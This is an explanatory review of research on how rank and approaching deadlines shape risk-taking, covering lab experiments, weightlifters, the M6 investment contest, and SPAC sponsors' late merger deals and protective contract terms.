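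Random assignment rules out the explanation that bold people end up at the bottom. Participants with low ranks also started with less money, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. But people with less money usually take less risk, so the smaller starting sums would tend to make low-ranked participants more cautious.

The experiment had three rounds, each with new groups and new ranks, and nothing carried over between them. Professionals took more risk when they were behind, even though they had no approaching deadline and could not catch up in a later round.

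### What leaders do

Measuring only volatility can miss the bets people make to catch up. Suppose one asset has a 10% chance of gaining 30% and a 90% chance of losing 3.3%. A second has a 90% chance of gaining 3.3% and a 10% chance of losing 30%. Both have an average return of zero and a volatility of 10%. If an investor is 10 points behind a rival who holds cash, the first asset gives the investor a 10% chance of catching up and the second gives no chance.

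In *Rank Matters* (2014), Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler gave students a choice between assets that differed mainly in skew. Students who were behind preferred positively skewed assets, which offer a small chance of a large gain. Those who were ahead preferred negatively skewed assets, which offer frequent small gains but carry a small risk of a large loss. Students showed these preferences even when rank did not affect their pay.

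This experiment shows that leaders also react to their position, and not necessarily by taking less risk. A leader who collects small gains from a negatively skewed asset looks cautious until a large loss occurs. The fund volatility tests described earlier would not detect the change of strategy among either leaders or laggards. Like the other experiments, however, this one compared people by their position rather than by how much time they had left.

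Leaders can also protect themselves by copying. According to Staněk's *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024), Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied contests between a leader and a challenger and found that both players' behaviour depends on how correlated the available strategies' returns are. As in Taylor's game between two funds, the leader wants to copy the challenger, who wants to be different, because of their positions rather than the end date.

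### Weightlifters

Weightlifting competitions offer larger rewards than laboratory experiments, and competitors cannot change the rules. Athletes announce a weight before each attempt, and a failed attempt earns nothing. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) used the announced weights to measure how much risk athletes intended to take, separately from whether they succeeded.

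Athletes just behind the leaders took the most risk. The leaders took less, and so did those far behind. A lifter far from a medal gains little by attempting a slightly heavier weight. This differs from Kirchler and colleagues' game, in which professionals in fourth, fifth and sixth place all took similar risks. It is closer to the behavior of fund managers with a performance bonus, who responded most when near the benchmark.

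As a competition goes on, athletes' ranks change and they have fewer attempts left. The finding compares athletes by rank, and all of them run out of attempts together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the approaching end.

### A year-long investment contest

The M6 competition, which ended in February 2023, ran for about a year, roughly as long as a fund's ranking period. Teams chose from 50 large US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. They could sell short and could submit a new portfolio every four weeks for twelve rounds. Prizes went to the top five teams over the year and the top three in each quarter, and a public leaderboard showed every team's rank.

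Each team's score was its total return divided by the volatility of its daily returns. Doubling every position would double both and leave the score unchanged, so a trailing team could not improve its chances just by taking bigger positions and had to hold different ones from its rivals. About three quarters of all positions were bets on rising prices, so the easiest way to differ was to sell short.

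Staněk worked out how a team should do this if it cared only about finishing first. He simulated the contest many times and solved the problem backwards from the last round, much as in the earlier SPAC sponsor example. The best strategy starts with mostly short positions, so that the team's results differ from those of most rivals. If the team gets into or near the lead, it switches to bets on rising prices so that rivals can't easily pull ahead. If it is far behind, or slightly behind with little time left, it sells short more heavily.

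Staněk then entered this strategy in a simulated contest against 162 teams that picked positions at random, and compared it with others.

| Strategy | Average score | Chance of first place | Chance of a top-20 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions, like the rivals | 3.0 | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| Equal holdings of all 100 assets | 6.4 | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Forecasting skill that nearly doubles the equal-holdings score | 11.8 | 1.5% | 26.9% |
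| Adjusting to rank and time, aiming for first | −6.8 | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| Adjusting to rank and time, aiming for the top 20 | −2.7 | 0.5% | 14.4% |

A team that adjusted to its rank had a negative average score but was more likely to win than one with forecasting skill. It was also much more likely to finish at the bottom. Holding everything in equal amounts gave a better average score than picking at random but almost no chance of first place. Adjusting helped only a little if a team just wanted to reach the top 20, which suggests that contests with a few large prizes encourage this behaviour most.

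When Staněk instead used the contest's actual prices and portfolios, the strategy aimed at first place won 5.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a typical team. Part of that advantage came from selling short in a year when prices did unusually badly. Neither comparison includes a team that stayed heavily short all year, so they don't show how much of the gain came from reacting to rank and the time left, and how much came from differing from the other teams.

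The actual results are consistent with the idea that being different mattered. Teams that sold short more than the median team took 24 of the 25 top-five places in the four quarterly rankings and the full-year ranking. They were also overrepresented at the bottom. In *Benchmarking M6 Competitors*, Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024) likewise found that the portfolios of teams with extreme results tracked market indices less closely. Randomly chosen portfolios could produce a winning score only if they combined short positions with bets on rising prices.

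None of this proves that the winners planned it. Staněk tested the spread of scores and found it consistent with every team having the same expected score, so luck alone could have produced the winners. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the contest may encourage risk because teams gain far more by winning than they lose by losing, whereas a professional manager wants to collect fees for many years. But the contest had no comparison group without prizes. Most teams also ended the year with modest gains or losses. Of the 163 that finished, only four lost 20% or more, and only two gained that much.

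Staněk's strategy depends on both rank and time left, but the evidence on what teams did is mostly about how much they sold short on average. The share of bets on rising prices stayed at about three quarters from the first round to the last, so teams as a whole did not turn to short selling as the end approached. Trailing teams could still have done so while leaders did the opposite, leaving the average unchanged. The quarterly prizes could be used to test this, because they gave teams a new deadline every three rounds. If deadlines matter, teams that trailed in a quarter should have sold short more in its last round than in its first, and then cut back when the next quarter began.

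## SPAC deals made near the liquidation date

SPAC sponsors with similar contracts announce mergers with different amounts of time left, one perhaps in the fourth month and another in the twentieth, so SPACs allow a comparison that the fund data and the ranking experiments do not. If sponsors lower their standards as liquidation approaches, shareholders should do worse in mergers announced late.

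### Timing and returns in the 2000s

Dimitrova (2017), in *Perverse incentives of special purpose acquisition companies*, tested this on 73 acquisitions that SPACs completed between 2004 and 2010. Another 46 SPACs from the same period liquidated. SPAC terms then differed from today's. A sponsor normally had 18 months to announce a deal and six more to close it, and the target had to be worth at least 80% of the SPAC's net assets. Shareholders could redeem only if they voted against the merger, and the merger failed if more than a set share of them, typically 20%, did so.

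For investors who stayed, the average SPAC had lost 51.9% four years after its IPO, while other companies that went public in the same years had gained 8.5%. The losses came after the merger. On average, the shares rose 4.4% between the merger's announcement and its completion, then fell 41.0% over the following year, when the market as a whole lost 1.3%.

Dimitrova subtracted from each SPAC's four-year return the average for other companies that listed in the same year. To test whether timing mattered, she regressed the difference on the logarithm of the number of days from IPO to merger announcement and on the square of that logarithm, which allows the relation to curve. Her controls included the size of the deal, the ownership and board of the merged company, and the way the SPAC paid its underwriters. Returns were highest when the sponsor announced a deal about a year after the IPO, and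 lower when the announcement came much earlier or much later. Dimitrova estimates an average shortfall of 8.8% for a deal at the end of the two years.

The table gives the shape of the curve, averaged over the seven versions of the regression that she published.

| Time from IPO to announcement | Four-year return compared with the best date |
|---|---|
| 3 months | −51 points |
| 6 months | −12 points |
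| 12 months | about 0 |
| 18 months | −7 points |
| 24 months | −17 points |

The coefficients therefore imply a larger shortfall at 24 months than the 8.8% Dimitrova reports. Her figure fits a deal announced after about 19 months.

The curve falls much more steeply on the early side. Dimitrova suggests that some sponsors buy the first company they can get because they want their promote as soon as possible. But she measures returns over the four years after the IPO, so an early merger also leaves more time for the heavy losses that tend to follow mergers. Late deals therefore look better than they would if she had counted four years from the merger.

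The curve is less reliable at the late end than at the early end because Dimitrova fitted one smooth curve to 67 companies. If deals in the first few months did terribly and all later deals did equally well, the curve would still have to bend to fit the early deals, and it could turn down at the late end even though the late deals were no worse. Comparing deals from the last six months directly with deals from the middle of the period would be more convincing.

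### The underwriters' deferred fee

In these data, low returns are more strongly associated with deferred underwriting fees than with timing. When the underwriters had agreed to defer part of their fee until a merger closed, four-year returns were on average 47.9 percentage points lower. About two thirds of the SPACs had such an arrangement, and the deferred part averaged 42% of the fee. Dimitrova attributes the lower returns to underwriters with money at stake pushing sponsors towards any deal that will close. It was not unusual for the underwriter to introduce the target to the sponsor.

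The estimated harm was not greatest when an underwriter with a deferred fee also advised the SPAC on the merger, though it should have been if that explanation is right. Compared with SPACs that had neither arrangement, returns were about 50 points lower with a deferred fee alone, 68 points lower with the underwriter as adviser alone, and 49 points lower with both. The 68-point figure comes from only about four companies. Deferred fees became more common between 2003 and 2008, so SPACs with and without them tended to come from different years. Subtracting the returns of other new listings from the same year partly corrects for this.

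Even with these doubts, the difference between a 48-point gap and a 9-point gap is hard to ignore. But an underwriter who loses the deferred fee in a liquidation has a reason to favour a bad deal throughout the search, not only near the deadline. Only the 9-point gap is therefore evidence about the effect of the time left, while the 48-point gap is evidence about the effect of the payoff in a liquidation.

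### What a rise on announcement means

Researchers often judge a merger by its announcement return, the change in the share price around the announcement beyond what the market's movement explains. Dimitrova found an average of +1.5% over three days for deals that later closed and practically zero for deals that later fell through. Announcement returns also follow an inverted U, peaking after six or seven months, roughly half a year earlier than long-run returns.

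Investors bid up shares that went on to lose 41% in a year. Dimitrova points out one reason: an announcement return reflects how the news compares with what investors expected, so the price rises on a bad deal if they expected a worse one.

The right to redeem can also make the average announcement return positive when the average merger loses money for shareholders. Suppose that ten SPACs trade at $10 a share, the amount shareholders can redeem from the trust. Nine announce mergers that will leave their shares worth $7, and one announces a merger that will leave its shares worth $14. Holders of the first nine can still get $10 back, so those prices stay at about $10, while the tenth rises by 40%. The average announcement return is +4%, although the average merger is worth only $7.70 a share. Kiesel, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2022), in *SPAC merger announcement returns and subsequent performance*,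 make the same point about the floor under the price, which disappears once the merger closes.

A merger announcement can also raise the share price by bringing the redemption date forward. Suppose investors want 5 percentage points a year more than the trust earns. With 18 months left before liquidation, they will pay about $9.29 for a share with a trust value of $10. An announcement that lets them redeem in three months raises the price to $9.88, a gain of 6.3%, even if nobody wants to own the target. With six months left, the price is already $9.76, and the same announcement adds only 1.2%. Late deals can therefore have lower announcement returns even when they are as good as early ones. SPAC shares in Dimitrova's sample did trade below their trust value, by an average of 13.7% on the first day and 6.4% on the day of the announcement.

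Gahng and colleagues measured returns before and after mergers for more recent SPACs. Investors who bought units in the 458 SPAC IPOs of 2010 to 2020, and sold or redeemed before the merger, earned an average of 23.9% a year. They earned an average of 33.2% a year when a merger closed and 2% when the SPAC liquidated, and even the worst SPAC returned 0.51% a year. People who held shares of the merged company lost an average of 11.3% in the year after the merger. Weighting each merger by the public money left in it reduces the average loss to 3.0%, because most holders redeemed before the worst mergers.

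Gahng and colleagues found that late deals had lower returns both before and after the merger. The lower return before the merger is weak evidence that late deals were worse, because it is an annual rate, which is lower when the same total gain takes longer. For example, a gain of 15% is 15% a year over twelve months but 7.2% a year over twenty-four. The lower return after the merger is better evidence that late deals were worse.

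### Mergers that went ahead against the market's verdict

The share price relative to the trust value is a more useful signal than the price change. If a share trades below its trust value just before the vote, investors think the merger is worth less than their money back. Jenkinson and Sousa (2011) used this comparison in *Why SPAC Investors Should Listen to the Market* and found that more than half of the approved deals destroyed value immediately. Kiesel and colleagues report that the 43 mergers in that study lost an average of 24% in the six months after the vote. Investors who supported only the deals whose shares did not trade below trust value made large profits at low risk.

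Dimitrova sorted the mergers in her sample the same way. Of the 64 with price data, 43 traded below trust value on the day of the vote, by an average of 14.7%, and shareholders approved them anyway. Sponsors helped secure approval by buying extra shares on the open market between the announcement and the vote. They did this in 25 of the 43 deals that traded below trust value (58%), but in only 7 of the other 21 (33%). Jenkinson and Sousa argue that the sponsors were buying out holders who planned to vote no. A sponsor with a promote worth millions can afford to pay full trust value for shares that will soon be worth less.

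Sponsors no longer need to do this, because since 2010 shareholders have been able to vote for a merger and still redeem their shares. The price test is also less informative now. *The SPAC Trap* argues that redeeming is the better choice in the vast majority of SPACs, and a share that everyone intends to redeem will trade close to $10 however bad the deal is.

These results show that sponsors completed mergers they had good reason to think would hurt shareholders. But neither study sorts the bad deals by date, so the results don't show whether sponsors did this more often as the deadline approached.

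### Early and late deals after 2012

Kiesel and colleagues examined 236 mergers that sponsors announced between 2012 and June 2021 and later completed. For announcement returns, they split the sample at the median of 278 trading days after the IPO, or about 13 months. The sample for long-run returns had fewer companies and a median of about 15 months.

| | Early half | Late half |
|---|---|---|
| Average three-day announcement return | +10.3% | +5.2% |
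| Median three-day announcement return | +2.8% | +1.1% |
| Average return over 18 months, relative to the market | −8.6% | −32.0% |
| Average return over 24 months, relative to the market | +5.1% | −41.7% |

The difference in announcement returns looks large because a few announcements caused huge price rises. The medians differ by less than 2 percentage points. The SPAC boom may explain much of the rest, because this comparison does not control for the year. Announcement returns averaged 1.8% for deals from 2012 to 2019 and 12.7% for deals from 2020 and the first half of 2021. If 78% of the early half and 31% of the late half came from the boom, those averages would produce the whole gap. That split is very uneven, but a milder one would still account for part of the gap.

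The long-run returns are stronger evidence because Kiesel and colleagues also tested them in regressions that control for the year, the target's industry and size, and whether a leading bank took part. With these controls, late deals did significantly worse over 18 months. They also did worse over 24 months, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The 24-month averages are also fragile because one company beat the market by 1,352%, which alone adds about 29 points to the average of a group of 47. If it belonged to the early half, as that group's positive average suggests, the other early deals trailed the market by about 24% on average, and without it the gap between the halves would be about 17 points instead of 47. No single company distorts the 18-month figures nearly as much.

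For announcement returns, the late half includes mergers announced 14 months into a 24-month search, when the sponsor still has 10 months left. In the search model, a sponsor's standards drop sharply only when very few offers remain, so a split near the middle could understate a real deadline effect by including many deals made under no pressure. It could also pick up a gradual decline unrelated to the deadline. A later sample of SPACs from 2009 to 2024 also shows a late-deal gap of 4% to 8%.

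### Other reasons for poor late deals

A sponsor with few contacts may be slow to find a target and then find a poor one, whatever the deadline. Slow SPACs seem to differ from fast ones at the outset. *SPACs and their warrants* (2024) reports that SPACs that gave investors more warrants took longer to merge, attracted less outside money and had more redemptions. The sponsor sets the number of warrants at the IPO, long before any deadline pressure, and a little-known sponsor may have to offer more to sell the units. *Performance persistence of repeat SPAC sponsors* likewise argues that differences in sponsors' ability probably continue to drive differences in performance.

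The available controls for ability are crude. Kiesel and colleagues include the leading-bank measure because good banks may help find and negotiate better deals, and the 18-month result for late deals still holds with this control. Gahng and colleagues found that returns after the merger were slightly higher when the sponsor had experience in the target's industry, and when the SPAC had better underwriters. Dimitrova controls for sponsors' ownership and their seats on the merged company's board, but these describe the outcome of the deal more than the skill of the person who found it. Comparing early and late deals by the same sponsor would remove most of this problem.

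A capable sponsor could also make worse deals later. Sponsors presumably approach the most attractive companies first, and a merger in month 20 may be with the sixth choice because the first five said no. Controls for the target's size and industry can't account for this, because the sixth choice may be similar to the first in both. Dimitrova also controls for merger activity in the target's industry, but that helps only if good companies ran out across the whole industry.

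Shareholders may still want that sixth deal if it is worth more than the trust. *Fairness Opinions and SPAC Reform* (2023) treats a merger as fair to public shareholders if it gives them at least the $10 a share that they could redeem. A late deal worth $10.50 is no sign of a conflict of interest, even if an early one would have been worth $12. The late deals seem to fail this standard, since shares worth $10 at the merger would be unlikely to trail the market by an average of 32% within 18 months of the announcement. But the early half also trailed the market, by 8.6%. Sponsors seem to have accepted harmful deals throughout the search, and it is unclear how much worse the deadline made those deals.

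The deadline can also hurt shareholders without changing which company the sponsor picks. The target's owners can read the liquidation date in the SPAC's filings and hold out for a better price as that date approaches. Suppose a company worth $800 million merges with a SPAC that has $200 million in cash and 25 million shares, including the promote. If the owners accept 80 million new shares, the merged company has 105 million shares worth $9.52 each. If they hold out for 100 million, each share is worth $8.00.

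Overpaying for a good company would be a real effect of the deadline, but a different one from settling for a bad business. Profits could distinguish the two, since an overpriced good company should earn normal profits while its shares do badly. Dimitrova found that merged companies had lower profit margins than others in their industries, which suggests that overpayment is not the whole problem. However, she did not compare the profits of early and late deals. She controlled for the relative size of the two companies and for the share of the merged company that the target's insiders received. That share had no clear relation to long-run returns.

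Of the rival explanations, the studies account best for changing market conditions, though not completely. Half of the 50 SPACs from 2007 in Dimitrova's sample liquidated, and those that took nearly two years to merge did so in 2009, in the aftermath of the financial crisis. Her long-run comparison with other companies that listed in the same year removes much of the market's effect, and her results for announcement returns hold when she controls for the year. Kiesel and colleagues also control for the year in their long-run regressions.

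However, a SPAC's age at the announcement is the announcement date minus the IPO date, so controlling for both exact dates leaves no variation in age to study. Controlling only for the years leaves some variation, but it treats January and December as the same market, and SPAC prices changed substantially within 2021.

The long-run results may also make late deals look better than they were, because they exclude mergers that fell through. In Dimitrova's sample, those mergers were announced after an average of 464 days, compared with 389 for mergers that closed. If shareholders blocked the worst late deals, the long-run results include only the better ones. When her announcement returns include the failed deals, the inverted U remains but is about half as steep. That flatter curve doesn't show that the failed deals were harmless, because redemption keeps prices from falling much on bad news.

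### Liquidations and extensions

A deadline matters more if sponsors who miss it have to liquidate. In Dimitrova's sample, 46 of 119 SPACs liquidated. Kiesel and colleagues, citing the data firm SPAC Insider, give a liquidation rate of about a quarter for 2010 to 2015 and below a tenth for 2015 to 2020. They interpret the fall as a sign that sponsors were finding targets more easily. Separating the vote from redemption may also have helped, because shareholders no longer had to block the merger to get their money back.

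The boom then left far more sponsors looking for targets. Boardroom Alpha's *SPAC Market Review* (2021) counted over 570 SPACs still searching that December, many with deadlines approaching. It predicted that liquidations would rise, but that bad deals would rise much more, because most sponsors would do anything they could to complete a merger. Just over a year later, Gahng and colleagues warned that the liquidations they expected would lower the high average returns sponsors and early investors had earned.

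Many sponsors ask shareholders for more time instead. Barington/Hilco Acquisition raised about $43 million in its February 2015 IPO and had 18 months to find a merger. According to the *SPACs Internet Appendix*, it extended its deadline six times and liquidated in October 2018, almost 45 months after the IPO.

An extension costs the sponsor little compared with the promote it protects. The sponsor often adds a few cents a share to the trust to persuade shareholders not to redeem. Suppose holders of 80% of the public shares redeem when the $200 million SPAC from the first section asks for more time. Adding 5 cents for each of the 4 million remaining public shares would cost the sponsor $200,000, while the promote would be worth $40 million even after the mediocre merger in that example.

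Extensions also make the evidence on timing harder to interpret. Dimitrova and Kiesel et al. both count the days since the IPO, which reliably indicates the time left only if every SPAC has the same deadline and keeps it. A sponsor who announces a merger in month 23 may be a few weeks from liquidation or may have just won another six months. A SPAC with an 18-month deadline is under more pressure in its sixteenth month than one of the same age with a 24-month deadline. If the deadline itself lowers the quality of deals, the SPAC with the shorter deadline should accept worse ones, whereas a shortage of good targets or a weak sponsor would affect both alike.

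## SPAC contract terms and individual cases

Because SPACs have different deadlines, Leal and colleagues measure each SPAC's age relative to its own maximum life, including all available extensions. Their March 2026 working paper covers 1,231 SPACs that went public between November 2009 and August 2024. By the end of that period, 625 had completed a merger, 402 had liquidated, and the rest were still searching or had announced a merger that had not closed. Leal and colleagues also read the prospectuses of the 625 that merged to see whether the terms sponsors accepted at the IPO improved late deals.

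### The chance of a merger as time runs out

The merger hazard is the chance that a SPAC finds a merger target in a given period, given that it has not already found one. Suppose 100 SPACs start searching, 80 find targets in the first 18 months and 10 more find them in the next three. The hazard for those three months is 50%, not 10%, because only 20 SPACs were still searching when the period began.

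Leal and colleagues estimated the hazard with this formula:

hazard = pγ(γd)^(p − 1)

Here d is the SPAC's age in days, rescaled so that every SPAC has a maximum life of 365 days, and γ captures the features of the SPAC and the market. The shape parameter, p, determines how the hazard changes with age. The hazard is constant if p is 1, rises at a constant rate if p is 2, and rises at an increasing rate if p is above 2. The estimate of p is 2.113, so a SPAC's hazard at its deadline is about 2.2 times its hazard at the halfway point.

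The hazard clearly rises, but the evidence that it accelerates is weak. The estimate is less than two standard errors above 2 (standard error 0.066). The formula also allows only a smooth curve, so it could not show a sudden rush of mergers in the last few weeks.

A rising hazard also doesn't show that sponsors are harming their investors. In the earlier search example with eight offers, the sponsor has a 26% chance of accepting the fourth offer and accepts the eighth whatever it is. A sponsor who used the investors' threshold would also become less choosy, accepting the fourth offer 21% of the time and the eighth 40% of the time. Leal and colleagues point out that sponsors may also search harder as the deadline approaches, so they compare how the deals turned out.

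### Which deals count as late

A deal counts as late in this study if its estimated hazard is in the top tenth among SPACs that merged. The hazard depends on γ as well as the SPAC's age, so some "late" deals may have had plenty of time left. At any given age, a SPAC with a US target has 4.2 times the estimated hazard of one without. By the formula, a SPAC that has a US target and is 28% of the way through its life has the same hazard as an otherwise identical SPAC with a foreign target at its deadline.

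Leal and colleagues regard this as a better measure than a count of days, because it adjusts for features that make a merger more or less likely. One of those features is the share of shareholders who redeem. A SPAC whose shareholders all redeem has 2.2 times the estimated hazard of one whose shareholders all stay. But shareholders redeem after the announcement, and more redeem when they dislike the deal, so the late group may partly consist of unpopular deals. The comparisons of returns control for redemptions and for US targets, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

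Under this definition, late deals had lower announcement returns than other deals, by 4.0 percentage points over three trading days, 5.4 points over seven and 8.1 points over 21. The average return for all deals was about 5%. These gaps are consistent with Dimitrova's earlier finding that late deals did worse, but they could be partly due to SPAC shares trading closer to their trust value near liquidation, so an announcement has less of a discount to remove.

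### Six contract terms

Leal and colleagues looked for six terms that either tie the sponsor's reward more closely to the merged company's shares or limit the value of the warrants.

| Term | What it does | Share of merged SPACs |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant lockup | Stops holders from exercising warrants for a time, almost always 30 days after the merger | 85% |
| Long share lockup | Stops the sponsor from selling its shares for a year or more, often with early release if the price stays above $12 | 78% |
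| Warrant price change | Lowers the warrants' exercise price if the SPAC issues many new shares cheaply to complete the merger | 65% |
| Make-whole | Lets the merged company make holders swap their warrants for a fixed number of shares while the share price is between $10 and $18 | 34% |
| Forward purchase | Commits the sponsor to buy new shares at $10 on the day the merger closes | 14% |
| Earnout forfeiture | Takes shares from the sponsor if the merged company misses its performance targets | 4% |

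A forward purchase has the clearest effect on the sponsor, because it can make a bad merger worse for the sponsor than liquidation. Suppose the sponsor of the $200 million SPAC from the first section, who holds 5 million promote shares, has also agreed to buy 3 million shares at $10. If a bad merger leaves the shares at $3, the promote is worth $15 million but the sponsor loses $21 million on the purchase, and would do better to let the SPAC liquidate. If a mediocre merger leaves the shares at $8, the promote is worth $40 million and the purchase loses only $6 million, so the sponsor still gains. The sponsor would turn down that deal only if the purchase exceeded 20 million shares, or $200 million, which is as much as the SPAC raised from the public.

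The make-whole term caps the value of investors' warrants, which gives investors who plan to redeem their shares less reason to approve a merger.

It is less clear whom the warrant price change protects. If the SPAC issues enough new shares at $9, the exercise price typically falls from $11.50 to 115% of the issue price, or $10.35. This makes each warrant more valuable, which should make investors keener on the merger. Leal and colleagues argue that the threat of this extra dilution discourages sponsors from issuing cheap shares, and that the term also lowers the price at which the company can call in the warrants. In a brief search, they found no completed deal that had triggered the term.

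Their model predicts that both kinds of term raise the sponsor's acceptance threshold, partly because it assumes that the terms make continuing the search more valuable to the sponsor. That assumption is questionable for terms that take money away from sponsors, because a sponsor who expects less from future deals has less reason to wait for one.

### Late deals with and without the terms

The average SPAC had slightly fewer than three of the six terms. Leal and colleagues found that each additional term raised the three-day announcement return by 2.2 percentage points more for late deals than for earlier ones. The next table shows the implied gap in returns between late and earlier deals with the same number of terms.

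| Number of terms | Late deal's three-day return, compared with an earlier deal |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10.9 points |
| 2 | −6.5 points |
| 3 | −4.3 points |
| 5 | +0.1 points |

Closing the gap therefore takes five of the six terms. Leal and colleagues conclude that the terms matter only for late deals, because their effect on earlier deals was not statistically significant. But that estimate was a gain of 1.1 points per term with a standard error of 0.9, which is compatible with both no effect and a gain of 2 points or more.

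Leal and colleagues then tested individual contract terms and found that no single one had a significant effect on late deals. The best combination was a forward purchase, a make-whole and a warrant price change, which raised the three-day return of late deals by 9.5 percentage points, about twice the 4.8-point gap for late deals without the combination.

That figure needs a good deal of caution. Six terms make 15 pairs and 20 triples, and Leal and colleagues tested all the ones they could estimate. About one test in twenty comes out significant by chance. They found seven significant combinations, more than chance would normally produce, but these are not independent evidence, because all of them contain a forward purchase with a make-whole, a warrant price change or both. Adding a warrant lockup to either of the two significant pairs does not change the estimate at all, presumably because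 it involves the same deals.

There must also be few of those deals. The main comparison covers 397 mergers, so about 40 count as late. If forward purchases are as common in late deals as in other mergers, about six late deals had one, and fewer had all three terms. Leal and colleagues do not report the actual number.

Over the longest window, 21 trading days, neither the number of terms nor the best combination had a significant effect, while the average late gap was largest. Leal and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to other news, which adds noise to longer windows. That is plausible, since the estimated gain per term rises to 3.7 points and only its precision gets worse, but the gain from the best combination falls to 5.4 points.

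Sponsors set these terms before they start searching, so a sponsor in trouble can't add them later to rescue a weak deal. But sponsors still choose the terms, and one who can promise to buy tens of millions of dollars of shares is probably richer and better connected than one who can't, and may find better targets at any date. Leal and colleagues could reply that this advantage should show up in early deals too. It might not, though, if strong sponsors merge late because they are patient, while weak sponsors merge late because nobody wanted to merge with them sooner.

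The most serious gap is that Leal and colleagues collected the terms only for SPACs that merged. If the terms make sponsors pickier, SPACs that have them should liquidate more often, because their sponsors will reject some deals that others would accept. The sample cannot test this. Among merged SPACs, the hazard rose more steeply for those with two terms or fewer (a shape of 3.346) than for those with three or more (2.573). This fits a last-minute rush by less constrained sponsors, but the comparison excludes sponsors who liquidated instead of merging.

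Profits offer a partial check on announcement returns, because a redemption right limits how far the share price can fall but not how low profits can go. In the first year after the merger, late deals with none of the terms had a return on assets (net income as a percentage of total assets) 67 percentage points lower than earlier deals with none. Each term narrowed the gap by 19 points, though this estimate was only weakly significant. In the second year the gap was 49 points and each term narrowed it by 21, so a late deal with three terms did better than an earlier one. This suggests that late deals without protection involved worse businesses and not just worse prices. However, return on assets is erratic for young companies, and in the second year the terms were also associated with somewhat higher profits among earlier deals.

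### Earnouts in a model of the deal

Sponsors often change their own pay when they negotiate a merger, long after publishing the prospectus. In an earnout, the sponsor keeps some of its promote shares only if the share price later reaches a set level, such as $15. In *The Incentives of SPAC Sponsors*, Feng, Nohel and colleagues (2023) estimated how much earnouts and other reforms would help shareholders. They modeled the negotiation, fitted the model to real deals completed by March 2022, and then changed the rules in the model.

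The sponsor in this model cares somewhat about the shareholders. Leaving outside financing aside,

sponsor's gain = value of the promote + (1 − ℓ) × gain or loss of the shareholders who stay

where ℓ is the share of the shareholders' gains and losses that the sponsor ignores. Suppose ℓ is 0.2 and the $200 million SPAC makes the mediocre merger, with shares ending at $8. If nobody redeems, shareholders lose $40 million, which the sponsor feels as a loss of $32 million. The promote is worth $40 million, so even this fairly conscientious sponsor goes ahead. If holders redeem 90% of the shares, those who stay lose only $4 million between them, and the sponsor has even less reason to hesitate.

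Feng and colleagues found that ℓ varies widely among sponsors. Shareholders could expect returns 19 percentage points lower with the fifth of sponsors who ignored them most than with the fifth who ignored them least. Three reforms had the following effects.

| Change in the model | Gain in shareholders' return |
|---|---|
| Tie another 10% of the promote to earnouts | 1.8 points |
| Issue 10% fewer warrants | 0.28 points |
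| Remove investors' errors in interpreting the deal terms | 7.45 points |

Earnouts helped shareholders most when sponsors gave the least weight to shareholders' interests. In the example, tying half the promote to a $15 share price would cut the sponsor's reward for the $8 merger from $40 million to $20 million and leave the reward for a $16 merger at $80 million. This would give the sponsor a stronger reason to look for the better deal, but a sponsor with no time left would still accept the $8 merger because $20 million is more than it would get from a liquidation.

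The model starts after the sponsor has found a target, so its estimates apply to deals at any date and cannot show whether earnouts help more near the deadline. Leal and colleagues' data add little, because only 4% of their merged SPACs had an earnout forfeiture in the prospectus. The estimated effect of that provision on late deals was a gain of 3.9 points, with a standard error of 5.7.

The two studies disagree more clearly about warrants. Feng and colleagues argue that warrants mainly dilute the other shareholders when the shares do well, which is rare for the worst sponsors' deals, so issuing fewer of them hardly helps. Leal and colleagues stress that warrants give investors a reason to consent to bad deals. They also compared the 34 merged SPACs that issued no warrants with other SPACs that made deals at a similar stage. Announcement returns were higher for the late deals without warrants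 but lower for the earlier ones, and 34 SPACs are too few to settle the matter.

### Sponsors in South Korea

South Korean sponsors pay far more for their shares than American sponsors do, and they hold a smaller stake. The typical Korean sponsor pays 1,000 won for a share that the public buys at 2,000 won, according to Asia Business Daily's *FSS Warns General Investors About SPAC Investments* (2023), and sponsors hold about 10.5% of the shares after the IPO. An American sponsor usually pays about half a cent for a share that the public buys at $10, and holds 20%.

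Korean shareholders have also done better. *De-SPAC performance under better aligned sponsor contracts* (Chiang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the share price after a Korean merger tends to stay above the SPAC's original price, whereas in the United States it generally falls below. Shareholders' average returns were positive or at least not negative, and the merged companies increased their investment more than similar private firms did. An earlier draft of the paper reports that firms less likely to meet the normal listing requirements were more likely to use a SPAC, so unusually strong targets don't seem to explain the Korean results.

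The interests of sponsors and public investors in Korean SPACs are better aligned, but still far from fully aligned. If a merger leaves the shares at 1,600 won, the public loses 20% and the sponsor gains 60%. If no merger closes, the public gets its money back first and the sponsor takes a loss. In the 54 mergers between 2019 and September 2022, ordinary investors earned 62.1% on their money and sponsors earned 210%. In 2023 the Financial Supervisory Service, Korea's market regulator, warned that these incentives might lead the securities firms behind the SPACs to pursue mergers against investors' interests, according to Asia Business Daily. Institutions had sold 95.4% of their shares before the merger, which left few large shareholders to object.

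Korea's deadline also differs from that of the United States. Sponsors have three years to merge, according to Asia Business Daily's *SPAC IPO Volume Plummets Last Year... Merger Success Rate Only 38.5%*. The low success rate could mean that Korean sponsors are willing to walk away from poor deals, as their contracts should encourage them to do, or equally that there are too few targets. *What has been changed in SPAC mergers?*, a study of Korean SPACs since their introduction in 2010, favours the second explanation, because later SPACs took longer to merge and paid more when they did.

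SPACs in the two countries differ in their contracts, deadlines, targets and regulators, so a comparison of average returns cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. It does show that SPAC mergers do not have to lose money for shareholders on average. Researchers would have to compare early and late deals within Korea to learn whether better contracts prevent a decline near the deadline.

### Pershing Square Tontine

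Pershing Square Tontine Holdings, the largest SPAC ever, had unusual terms and was run by the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman. It raised $4 billion in July 2020 by selling 200 million units at $20 each. It did not complete a merger within 24 months, so its charter required it to return the money, about $20.05 a share (Renaissance Capital, 2022).

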